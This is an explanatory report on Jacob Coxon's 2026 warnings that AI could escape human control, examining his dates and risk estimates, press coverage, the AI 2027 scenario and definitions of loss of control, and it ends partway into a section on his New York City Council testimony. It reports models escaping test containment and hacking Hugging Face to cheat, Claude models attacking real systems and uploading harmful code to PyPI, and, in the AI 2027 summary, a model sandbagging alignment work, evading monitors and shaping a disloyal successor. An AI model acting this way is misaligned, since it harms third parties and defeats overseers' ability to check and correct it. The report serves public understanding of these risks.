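# Jacob Coxon's claims about when AI could escape human control, September and October 2026

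## Who is Jacob Coxon, and what did he warn about?

Jacob Coxon is a British artificial intelligence researcher who helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that both companies were racing to build enormously powerful systems without acting responsibly. The thread drew more than 90 million views in its first day. He then gave a series of interviews, and over the next weeks he added dates and estimates of the risk to his warning.

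Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), a TIME magazine interview reprinted by the newspaper The Bhutanese, gives the fullest early account of him. Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge, moved into AI, and spent about three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Some coverage combined the two jobs, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he had spent three years at Anthropic. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon says he was there for four months, so nearly all of his experience comes from OpenAI. He left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, but he still holds equity in OpenAI.

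Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a modern AI model. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text and other data, and the model repeatedly predicts what comes next. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make its next predictions slightly better. Much of a model's raw ability comes from this stage. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and work through long tasks.

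Coxon's job was to make models more capable, whereas most of the prominent researchers who had left AI companies with public warnings had worked on safety, according to TIME. He was also less senior than some of them. *‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, called him "relatively junior".

Coxon had moved to Anthropic partly because it had a better reputation for safety, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. Months at the company did not reassure him, and by September he trusted no company to responsibly develop AI that outperforms people at a broad range of tasks. He told TIME he had concluded that AI development was speeding up and that it was not under control. No single discovery prompted him to leave.

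### The resignation thread

Coxon opened by accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for it, and Gold and colleagues note that some researchers think it has already arrived while others expect it never will. Coxon said such systems would "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources".

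"Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) treats this as hypothetical. The TIME interview uses the term more loosely, so that it already applies to a company that uses its powerful internal models to speed up work on the next ones. The difference matters for any forecast because self-improvement in the loose sense happens by degrees, while the strict sense sets a threshold that may be crossed without anyone noticing.

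Coxon faulted his two employers for different things. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. At Anthropic they had, but they believed they had to get there first because no one else would act responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises his complaint as being that the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not that it was fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that in the future a company under pressure to race will cut corners or skip steps in oversight.

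Headlines focused on one sentence, in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting other people's belief, including the date, which is usually read as the end of 2029. The rest of the thread leaves little doubt that Coxon took the danger seriously himself, but he gave no probability of his own, and "could" is compatible with one chance in two or one in a thousand.

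Two of Coxon's former colleagues backed his account within a day or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CNN's story misreported this as under 10%. Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036, well past the date Coxon gave, and he added that he thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, came closer to Coxon's timing. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that this could happen in the next few years. He also said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

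That is decent evidence that the belief is common among safety researchers at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about "the people building AI" in general, and Coxon's own remarks count against generalizing that far. He told TIME that OpenAI has many more people who are there just for the money or have not really thought about the stakes, and people who have not thought about the stakes can hardly hold an earnest belief about them. The chief executives of both companies, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, did sign a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers voice more fear in private than in the press, but outsiders cannot verify this, as Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* observed.

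Coxon ended the thread with an appeal to researchers still at the companies. He asked whether they wanted to start a superintelligent "RL run" without a rigorous understanding of the system's mind. RL, or reinforcement learning, is a stage of training in which the model tries things and the training software reinforces whatever earns a high score. He also asked whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He had often encountered the first attitude. He discussed his decision with many colleagues before leaving, and he described to TIME an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can.

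At minimum, Coxon wanted the leading companies to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. He wrote in the thread that preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

### How people could lose control

The warning depends on a chain of events: AI speeds up AI research, AI systems then become more capable faster than people learn to understand them, and people end up unable to correct the systems they have built. There is some evidence for each step, but any of them might not happen.

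Coxon's evidence for the first came from mathematics, his old subject. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. TIME reported that, according to the company, the work took roughly 10,000 AI agents running at once over 88 hours. If AI agents can speed up AI research in the same way, better models will produce still better models sooner, and the gains will compound. They may not be able to, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step, whereas an idea for training a model usually has to be tested in experiments that take time and a lot of computing power. Still, Hubinger wrote in a follow-up post that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought, and that he feared it would lead to superintelligence.

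The second link concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from rules that developers write. As a result, according to Marks, companies have methods that can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but none that can robustly align them. Checking a model's alignment is also hard. Coxon told Axios that models recognising when they are being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere. If each generation of models arrives sooner than the last, developers also have less time to check.

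*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies hope to solve this by having more powerful models work out how to make later models safer. Marks similarly describes the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", as making AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. If that works, understanding speeds up along with capability, and the argument fails at this step. The danger is that a model with a subtle flaw trains the next one and nobody can detect the problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the hopeful version in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned, and in the same post favoured slowing down.

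For the third link, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of the infrastructure meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on the test. Coxon told TIME that losing control of AI was no longer a distant concern, and the incident does show that a capable model may break through a barrier to score well on a test. It is much weaker evidence of a lasting loss of control, because people could still intervene. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had disclosed a similar breakout, and OpenAI both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards.

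Whether people can still intervene depends on how an AI model is deployed as well as on the model itself. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, emphasise the setting in which people use the system, the tools and resources it can reach, and the permissions they give it. People choose these conditions, which is a reason to doubt that more capability automatically leads to loss of control. But the researchers expect economic and strategic pressure to push companies and governments to grant more access, and they say a very advanced system might manipulate people into granting it access or gain access without their help.

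Coxon told TIME that escape from human control is "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" if nobody acts to prevent it. He was describing the current path, with companies racing and no slowdown or binding rules, and he thought it could change. He wrote in the thread that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements on pace between American companies more viable.

### Loss of control, takeover and extinction

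Coxon describes three different outcomes, though one may lead to another. In the TIME interview he speaks of things spiralling out of control. In the thread he writes of systems that acquire real power, and of AI killing everyone.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems whose actions matter. If thousands of AI agents ran a country's payments and power grid, began to ignore some instructions, and couldn't be switched off without wrecking the economy, people would have lost control even though no AI system ruled over them. An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs. People might survive a takeover and live well or badly under it. Extinction means that nobody survives, and it could happen without a takeover if a person used a perfectly obedient AI system to design a pandemic.

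Published definitions do not clearly distinguish these. Stix and colleagues reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus, even on whether lost control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is permanent, while the International AI Safety Report, a multinational scientific review, uses the term for cases with no clear path back. Stix and colleagues propose sorting events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as the extinction of humanity.

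On that scale, the Hugging Face attack looks like a deviation. But Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because they consider it too uncertain, so the scale has no obvious place for a takeover that people survive, which is one of the things Coxon seems to fear.

The probabilities of these separate events also constrain one another. Every takeover is a loss of control, so by any given date a takeover cannot be more probable than a loss of control, and extinction through a takeover cannot be more probable than the takeover. Someone may consistently think loss of control likely and extinction unlikely. Survey answers do not always follow this kind of ordering. Nolan cites a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe. The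 figure was 10% when the question specified that this would happen through humanity losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one route to such an outcome, so the second answer should have been no higher than the first. A percentage from Coxon or anyone else is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which event it refers to.

Coxon spoke of dates or degrees of risk on three main occasions. First, he looked ahead to the end of 2027 in a Wall Street Journal interview about his resignation. The Journal was first to report his comments, and he then expanded on them in the thread, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. Second, Fox News and other broadcasters asked him about the years before 2030 during what Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* called his media tour.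 Third, he addressed the New York City Council.

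## What did he tell the Wall Street Journal about the end of 2027?

Coxon gave his earliest date for when AI could escape human control to Amrith Ramkumar, a technology reporter at the Wall Street Journal, on 8 September 2026, the day he resigned. Ramkumar's article, *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears* (2026), appeared the same day. It quotes Coxon as saying "we're on track for a lot of the most aggressive of these scenarios", in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", meaning the end of 2027. He gave no other date in the article, and no probability.

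Coxon's date is best read as a forecast for the current path. In the full text, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, Ramkumar makes clear that Coxon distrusted the companies unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together. Coxon had also recently signed a statement asking governments to coordinate on a way to slow AI development, in case self-improving models make that necessary. He would have had little reason to sign it if he thought the course was fixed. More than 1,000 AI researchers signed the statement, as did Amodei and Pachocki.

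### What the sentence commits him to

"On track" is the strongest part. It means that AI progress had kept up with the fast scenarios as of September 2026, and it suggests that they will continue to unfold unless something intervenes, which is a stronger claim than saying they are possible. "A lot of" weakens the claim slightly, since it could mean many of the scenarios or much of what happens in them, but not all.

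An "aggressive" scenario is a forecast in which AI progresses at close to the fastest pace its author thinks plausible. The AI systems in it need not be hostile. "Most aggressive" means the fastest end of the range. "These" presumably refers to something earlier in the conversation that Ramkumar did not print.

The word "could" adds a second uncertainty, because people might keep control even if progress stays on the fastest course. The two probabilities multiply. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that progress keeps pace with the aggressive scenarios through 2027, and a 50% chance of losing control if it does, would put the chance of losing control in this way at 30%. Someone who agrees about the pace but puts the second figure at 5% would get 3%, and both could sincerely say what Coxon said.

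"Out of control" is the vaguest phrase. Coxon told TIME that things were already not under control, so what he feared for the end of 2027 must be worse than the situation in September 2026. The best clue is his remark in the same Journal interview that he fears AI systems could advance enough to refuse commands once they begin to improve on their own. That fits loss of control, but it does not mean that AI will have taken over by then, let alone that everyone will be dead.

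### How the sentence changed in the retelling

Leaving out "on track" removes most of the claim, because a person could accept that "in aggressive scenarios AI could become uncontrollable" while thinking those scenarios absurd. Crowdfund Insider came closer with a paraphrase in which the most aggressive timelines "already look plausible". But "plausible" is weaker than "on track", and the paraphrase applies "already" to how the timelines look now, whereas Coxon used it to stress how early people might lose control.

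A headline saying that AI will be out of control by 2027 overstates Coxon's claim, because it changes "could" to "will" and omits the scenarios. Adding that he "fears" this makes it an opinion, but still presents a single outcome rather than a possibility. "By 2027" is also a poor substitute for "by the end of next year", because it can mean by 1 January 2027, less than four months after he spoke. The headline on Ramkumar's article had no date.

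The next evening, in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Ramkumar told the presenter, Geoff Bennett, that Coxon was talking about major risks "late next year or the year after", with human extinction possibly following later. That extends the period to the end of 2028. Coxon may have said more in the interview than Ramkumar printed, or Ramkumar may have been speaking loosely on air. The printed quotation is better evidence of Coxon's own wording than Ramkumar's televised summary.

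Bennett also said Coxon put the chance of AI ending humanity at roughly 10%. That figure seems to have come from Hubinger's estimate, which Ramkumar had attributed to a top Anthropic scientist a few minutes earlier. Ramkumar then added that people with these worries are "not saying it's a high probability necessarily". He was describing a group of researchers, so we can't infer Coxon's own estimate from the remark.

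### An aggressive scenario, month by month

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems to do its AI research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, trails by a few months. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. The story has two endings, a "race" ending in which people lose control of AI and a "slowdown" ending in which they keep it.

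Much of the story depends on how far AI speeds up research, which it expresses as a multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means the company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one month as it would have made in ten months without AI. The story attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. New chips arrive no faster than before, so with a multiplier of 10, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast.

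| Month | Main step in the race ending of *AI 2027* | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists OpenBrain's researchers | 1.5× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | 4× |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the AI research | 10× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research and works against OpenBrain | 50× |
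| October 2027 | An oversight committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | not stated |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed to serve its own ends | not stated |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 wins the trust of senior officials | not stated |

In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed. This automates the coding, but research goes only four times as fast, because somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the experiments take time and computing power. The larger speedup comes when the models learn to make those decisions too.

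The models' goals go wrong gradually. OpenBrain trains them mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, with a smaller effort to make them honest. Where answers are hard to check, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest, so it reinforces both. Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up failures, though it is not plotting against anyone. Agent-4 gets much more of the same training. By September it puts research progress and its own influence ahead of OpenBrain's written rules, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

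OpenBrain relies on older models to watch the newer ones, but Agent-3 can no longer follow Agent-4's internal reasoning, which is not in English. The safety team notices that Agent-4 performs better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes that read its internal activity keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover, but these probes also give false alarms. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. DeepCent is two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to carry on after some quick fixes.

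Agent-4 never breaks out of its datacentre because it doesn't need to. Officials and executives keep giving the models more responsibility, and Agent-5 is very good at encouraging them. This is quite different from the Hugging Face attack and closer to what Stix and colleagues worried about, that people would grant AI systems more and more access.

According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Even then, they could probably shut down Agent-5 if they tried, so the scenario barely meets a strict definition of loss of control by Coxon's date. Human extinction follows in mid-2030. In the meantime the economy booms, most people are delighted, and the few who warn that Agent-5 is gathering power have only circumstantial evidence. If events took this course, the public would not be able to tell on 31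 December 2027 whether Coxon had been right.

The slowdown ending follows the same events up to the committee's decision, including equally fast AI progress, but people keep control. This illustrates why "could" matters in Coxon's sentence.

### Did Coxon mean this scenario?

There is no public evidence that he did. He knew *AI 2027*, since he told Booth that the AI Futures Project, which produced it, had inspired him. Gizmodo reports that he also spoke admiringly of it and the similar *AI 2040* in an interview with WIRED. One of his remarks to the Journal resembles a passage in *AI 2027*. Coxon found it "kind of insane" that such work happens "on the MacBooks of some engineers living in San Francisco" when the Manhattan Project had a bunker in the desert. In the scenario, OpenBrain's employees also work from a San Francisco office, with security more typical of a tech company than a military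 operation. But anyone who had worked in the industry could have made the same complaint.

It is not clear that *AI 2027* is one of the "most aggressive" scenarios. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, one of the authors, recalls that when they published it, basically everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the events it describes. Their median dates, by which they thought the events as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later, and they have revised their forecasts since. A year can be the most likely one even if the events will probably happen in some other year. The team also thought that the improvement the scenario places in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. The scenario is extremely aggressive to someone who expects AI of this kind in the 2040s, but it was close to its authors'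 best guess.

Even if such a forecast was on track in September 2026, only the easier part of it would also have been tested by then. For the period up to the end of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From January 2027, their story depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, which they call much less predictable. Someone who expects progress to level off in 2027 might agree with Coxon about everything that had happened by the time he spoke.

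### "Crunchtime", "endgame" and competition

Coxon told Ramkumar that many of his colleagues in the industry now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the path towards self-improving models. Crunch time is the hectic stretch before a deadline, and an endgame is the last phase of a chess game, when a mistake may be impossible to repair. The words suggest that people building these models think the decisive period has begun and will be short, but they do not show that those people expect it to go badly. This supports Coxon's sense of timing more than his fear of losing control, and it is still only his account of what colleagues say. The language soon grew more dramatic. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), an article on the technology site eWeek about Coxon's warning and his WIRED interview, had "Crunch Time for Humanity" in its headline.

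Coxon also said, in Ramkumar's paraphrase, that safety trade-offs are inevitable when companies compete with one another and with Chinese upstarts. A company that holds back a model for another month of testing loses a month of sales. If it also keeps the model away from its own researchers, it loses a month of the model's help in building the next one, and that loss grows as AI does more of the research. At the 50× speed that OpenBrain reaches in September 2027, pausing for a month would mean giving up about four years of algorithmic progress at the old pace, just when the models were becoming hardest to understand.

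"Inevitable" is still a strong word from someone who told Axios he had seen no such compromise at Anthropic. He was predicting what the incentives would lead companies to do, which he could do without having seen it happen. Ramkumar explained on PBS News Hour that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic" but arguing that competition and the race with China prevent private companies from doing this safely, so governments have to get involved. Coxon and others who agree with him want a globally coordinated slowdown that includes China, in case AI becomes too powerful. Ramkumar thought that seemed like a long shot. If he was right, the condition on Coxon's forecast will probably still hold at the end of 2027.

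## What did he tell Fox News and other interviewers about the risk before 2030?

On the evening of 9 September, the day after he resigned, Coxon gave a later date and described a bigger event in an interview with Bret Baier on "Special Report", a Fox News programme. According to the programme's summary on X, Coxon warned that, without a slowdown, AI that improves itself could be "capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade". The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, reprinted the summary in a hostile opinion piece. The wording is Fox's, and Coxon may have put it differently.

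Even in Fox's version, Coxon's claim is only that AI systems might be "capable" of taking over by the end of 2029. A system with that ability might never try, or people might stop it. The forecast also applies only to the current path, so if companies and governments slowed down in 2027 and nothing terrible followed, that would not show that Coxon was wrong.

Fox also quoted Coxon directly, but none of the quotes includes a date. He called AI "possibly the most dangerous technology that humanity has ever created" and "basically out of science fiction". He then said there was "no other choice but to cooperate internationally", since an arms race would be a disaster unlike any people have caused before. He was talking here about a race between countries, whereas his thread had mostly been about one between two American companies.

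His call for regulation made the headline of Fox's written report, Shea's *Researcher who departed AI role over fears of racing into extinction* (2026). The headline quotes one word from him, "begging", and identifies those begging only as "people". On CNN the same evening, he used the word about AI companies.

Baier also recorded a podcast with Coxon, which Fox released on 10 September. Markey (2026), in *One on One*, introduces it with a warning that AI could pose an existential threat to humanity "within the next decade". Taken literally, that runs to September 2036, nearly seven years after the end of 2029. An existential threat also differs from a takeover, since it usually means a danger of human extinction or permanent ruin. The introduction does not show that Coxon changed his forecast overnight, because the wording is again Fox's and "by the end of the decade" is easy to confuse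 with "within the next decade".

### Today's systems and the next ones

Coxon does not think that today's AI could take over. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) paraphrases him as telling Anderson Cooper on CNN on 9 September that AI as it stands is no threat to civilisation. He was alarmed by how fast it was improving itself. CNN's post about the interview quotes him as saying that what is "most scary is if AI is used to make itself more intelligent". Gonzales reports that Coxon made the same distinction between present and future systems in his interview with WIRED.

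This makes the warning harder to test. Showing that the models of September 2026 are harmless would not count against it, because Coxon already accepts something close to that. The useful evidence is about how fast models are improving, how much of that progress comes from AI itself, and whether methods of control are keeping up.

TMZ also reported that Coxon believes AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" without regulation. In the thread, Coxon attributed that belief to the people building AI and did not include the condition about regulation.

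On 10 September he gave Megyn Kelly his first long interview since the thread. Her show's article, *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), lists among its topics the ways AI might wipe out humanity and why the danger grows "with each passing day". These are the show's descriptions, and they include no date or probability. Coxon also answered questions about his alleged political motives.

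CBS News spoke to him at about the same time, and its headline, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), again concerns what AI might become. He also said that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator,'" or other science fiction films. In *The Terminator*, a military computer system turns on humanity and starts a nuclear war. The comparison conveys how strange he finds the situation, but it poorly describes the mechanism he has in mind, which begins with ordinary research inside a company.

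Coxon was more specific about timing with WIRED, saying that colleagues had described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". He had used the same expression with the Journal, but without saying how long the period would last. A year or two would end between September 2027 and September 2028. Crunch time is when the important decisions have to be made, and their consequences could come later. For example, a company might hand most of its research to AI in 2028 and have a system capable of taking over in 2029.

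Coxon was also making career plans in case AI stayed under control, which suggests he thought there was a reasonable chance it would. Gizmodo reports that he told WIRED he might write independent commentary in the style of *AI 2027*. He might also work for an auditing agency or another outside body that checks on AI companies.

### A 10% chance of extinction

TMZ was the first to attribute a probability to Coxon after interviewing him itself, when he appeared on "TMZ Live" on 11 September. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) reports that "by his calculations" there is a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check. This is also a paraphrase. The figure is probably better treated as a personal judgement than as a calculation, since there are no past cases of extinction by AI from which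 to calculate a frequency.

Geoff Bennett had attributed the same figure to Coxon on PBS two days earlier, apparently confusing him with Hubinger. Coxon may have held that view all along, or he may have adopted a figure that was already circulating.

The TMZ figure does set an upper limit on one of the risks before 2030. Extinction by the end of 2029 would also be extinction within ten years, so anyone who puts the ten-year risk at 10% cannot consistently put the risk by the end of 2029 any higher. If the risk were the same every year, the chance by the end of 2029 would be about 3.4%, but there is no particular reason to expect an even spread. More of the risk might fall early if the next two years really are decisive, but more would fall late if an AI system takes several years to become powerful enough to cause extinction after people lose control of it.

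Coxon's 10% also assumes that companies don't get things in check. Someone could accept that figure but think there is an even chance that companies do, and that this would remove the danger entirely. They would then put the overall chance of extinction at 5%. The figure covers only extinction, so it sets no upper limit on the chance of a takeover that people survive, which could be much more likely.

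TMZ also asked Coxon about Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster who had accused people warning about AI of catastrophising and "techno-narcissism". According to TMZ, Coxon called that a fair criticism but insisted that he was not exaggerating and that everyone would start to notice as AI affected more of daily life. People probably will notice, but changes to their jobs and schools would mostly be evidence that AI is capable and widely used. In *AI 2027*, the public sees a booming economy until it is too late.

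Coxon gave his last major television interview that month to Bennett on 17 September, just after OpenAI disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026) opens with the worry that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to develop it safely. The introduction gives no new date or percentage for his warning.

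### How a safe model could lead to a dangerous one

If today's AI is no threat to civilisation, a lot would have to change for it to become one before 2030. Coxon gave only part of his explanation of how that could happen in most interviews, but the parts form a consistent account.

The scenario begins with a company that has a fairly safe model and puts it to work on AI research. Nothing goes wrong, and the next model is better, partly because of that help. The company then gives the new model more of the research. A safe model never has to turn dangerous in this scenario. The company replaces each model with its successor, and the danger lies in the model it has built after several rounds.

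The company will test every new model, but good results are less reliable when models can recognise a test. A careful developer would respond by testing for longer or finding ways to inspect the model's internal reasoning. Both take time, which a company racing its competitors is reluctant to spend.

Coxon worries more about the pace of AI development than about any existing model, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance of carrying a dangerous flaw that the tests miss. The chance that at least one such flaw gets through in a year is about 6% with three generations and about 22% with twelve. Better tests could lower the 2%, but Coxon fears that racing raises it because companies skip steps.

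He blames this on competition between companies rather than on unusually reckless people. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and on CNN he described the companies as "compelled to race toward building a deadly technology". This also answers The Daily Wire's objection that profit-seeking corporations have no reason to end the civilisation they make their money from. In Coxon's account, companies take a risk they dislike because they expect a rival to take it anyway, so none of them has to want a catastrophe.

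The risk then depends on why today's models are safe. If they are safe because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, the safety will wear off as they improve. If they are safe because developers have given them good goals, the safety could last if developers knew how to pass those goals on. According to *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path*, Hubinger, who agrees with Coxon, wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

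Recent accidents suggest that both explanations are partly true. On 9 September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The test environments had been connected to the open internet by mistake. According to Gonzales, the case that worried Anthropic most was one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful code to PyPI, a public library of code for the Python programming language, and the code ended up on 15 outside systems.

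Anthropic first said that the models appeared to believe the systems were part of the exercise, but later admitted that this was too strong. It found that Claude had explained away signs that it was on the real internet, and that models had continued despite the possibility of causing harm. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed. When they told the model outright that it was affecting the real internet, it mostly stopped. It never repeated the original upload, although in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

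That is partly reassuring. The models were trying to complete the task they had been given, they stopped in most cases when someone made the situation clear, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. They were also running without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products. But a model can be dangerous without being hostile. A system with much greater hacking ability and the same habit of pressing on and explaining away warning signs would do far more damage, and there might be nobody watching who could tell it to stop. Coxon cited incidents of this kind as evidence that the control problem remains unsolved. They support that claim, but they are much weaker evidence that the problem will still be unsolved in 2029.

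### From hacking to catastrophe

In public, Coxon describes the catastrophe in general terms. He talks about AI systems that can hack almost anything and gain power and resources, and about an international arms race. On CNN he used the attack on Hugging Face as his example. The Daily Wire complains that he never explains how AI gets from hacking one website to destroying humanity. It argues that an "air gap" separates the internet from most critical infrastructure in the United States, such as the control systems of nuclear plants.

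An air gap makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Stuxnet, sabotage software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. An AI system also might not need to break in anywhere. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains most of its power because officials trust it and keep giving it more.

The broader complaint is stronger, though Coxon could reply that nobody needs to predict a much stronger chess player's moves to know who will win. Chess players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI system starts with the access people have given it. To show that an AI smarter than us could take over, one has to explain how it would acquire factories, money, weapons or human helpers, and how long that would take. The timing matters a lot for a forecast that ends in 2029. Coxon may have discussed this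 with Kelly, whose show promised to cover the subject. The short television interviews mentioned the Hugging Face attack and human extinction, but gave viewers little explanation of what might happen in between.

### What he asked for

Cooper asked whether the companies' requests for regulation were just lip service. Coxon replied that they were "begging to be regulated". A company that wants to go slower can do so without regulation, but the request makes more sense if each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

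Two companies might each value a joint slowdown at 10, racing alone at 6, racing together at 2, and slowing down while the other races at 0. A company that thinks there is a 50% chance of its rival slowing down expects 5 from slowing down and 4 from racing, so it slows down. If it thinks the chance is only 20%, it expects 2 from slowing down and 2.8 from racing, so it races. It races because it trusts its rival less, even though its preferences haven't changed. A rule that binds both companies would give them the joint slowdown they both prefer.

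Coxon told Axios that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helps people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, companies could make some progress just by letting each other check what they are doing. But if they would rather win the race than have everyone slow down, checking will not be enough and someone will have to enforce a slowdown. Anthropic told WIRED that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate on building and releasing powerful models.

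The Daily Wire explains the begging less charitably, saying that leading companies want rules that shut out their competitors. Licences and paperwork that only rich companies can afford can have that effect, but the explanation fits Coxon's main proposal less well. He suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, perhaps followed by wider international agreements. Such limits would most restrict the leading companies, because their models are the ones good enough to do AI research.

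The proposal has other problems. An agreement between two companies would leave out Google DeepMind and every developer in China. It might still be a start, but Coxon insisted on Fox that countries must cooperate, which suggests that he did not think it would be enough. The companies would also have to decide what to limit. Engineers already use AI to write much of their code. If the companies allowed this but prohibited AI from running whole research projects, they would have to draw a line somewhere between the two, and Gonzales notes that there is no broad consensus on where to put it.

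In Fortune, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had left out what people most need to know: "What are we supposed to do about it?" That is unfair if "we" means governments and AI companies, since he had asked for limits on self-improvement, international agreements and possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable. But most of his audience could reasonably make the same complaint, because tens of millions of them had read that AI might kill everyone and nearly all his proposals were for others to carry out.

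According to Gonzales, Coxon remained enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine, and saw those benefits as a further reason to keep the technology under control. He was not asking the industry to give up on AI.

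## What did he tell the New York City Council?

Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026, almost four weeks after he resigned. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, quotes him as saying that on the current path "it is more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". He added that this "could end in human extinction". That statement gives a probability but no date. His September interviews had included dates, but the only probability from them was a paraphrase by TMZ.

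### Why the Council called a hearing

Hell Gate's *Grilling the New Masters of the Universe* (2026) reports that Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, announced the hearing in mid-September after a run of frightening news about AI, including Coxon's resignation. She convened it as a Committee of the Whole, in which all 51 members take part. The Council had last held one in 2022, on the city's response to the migrant crisis.

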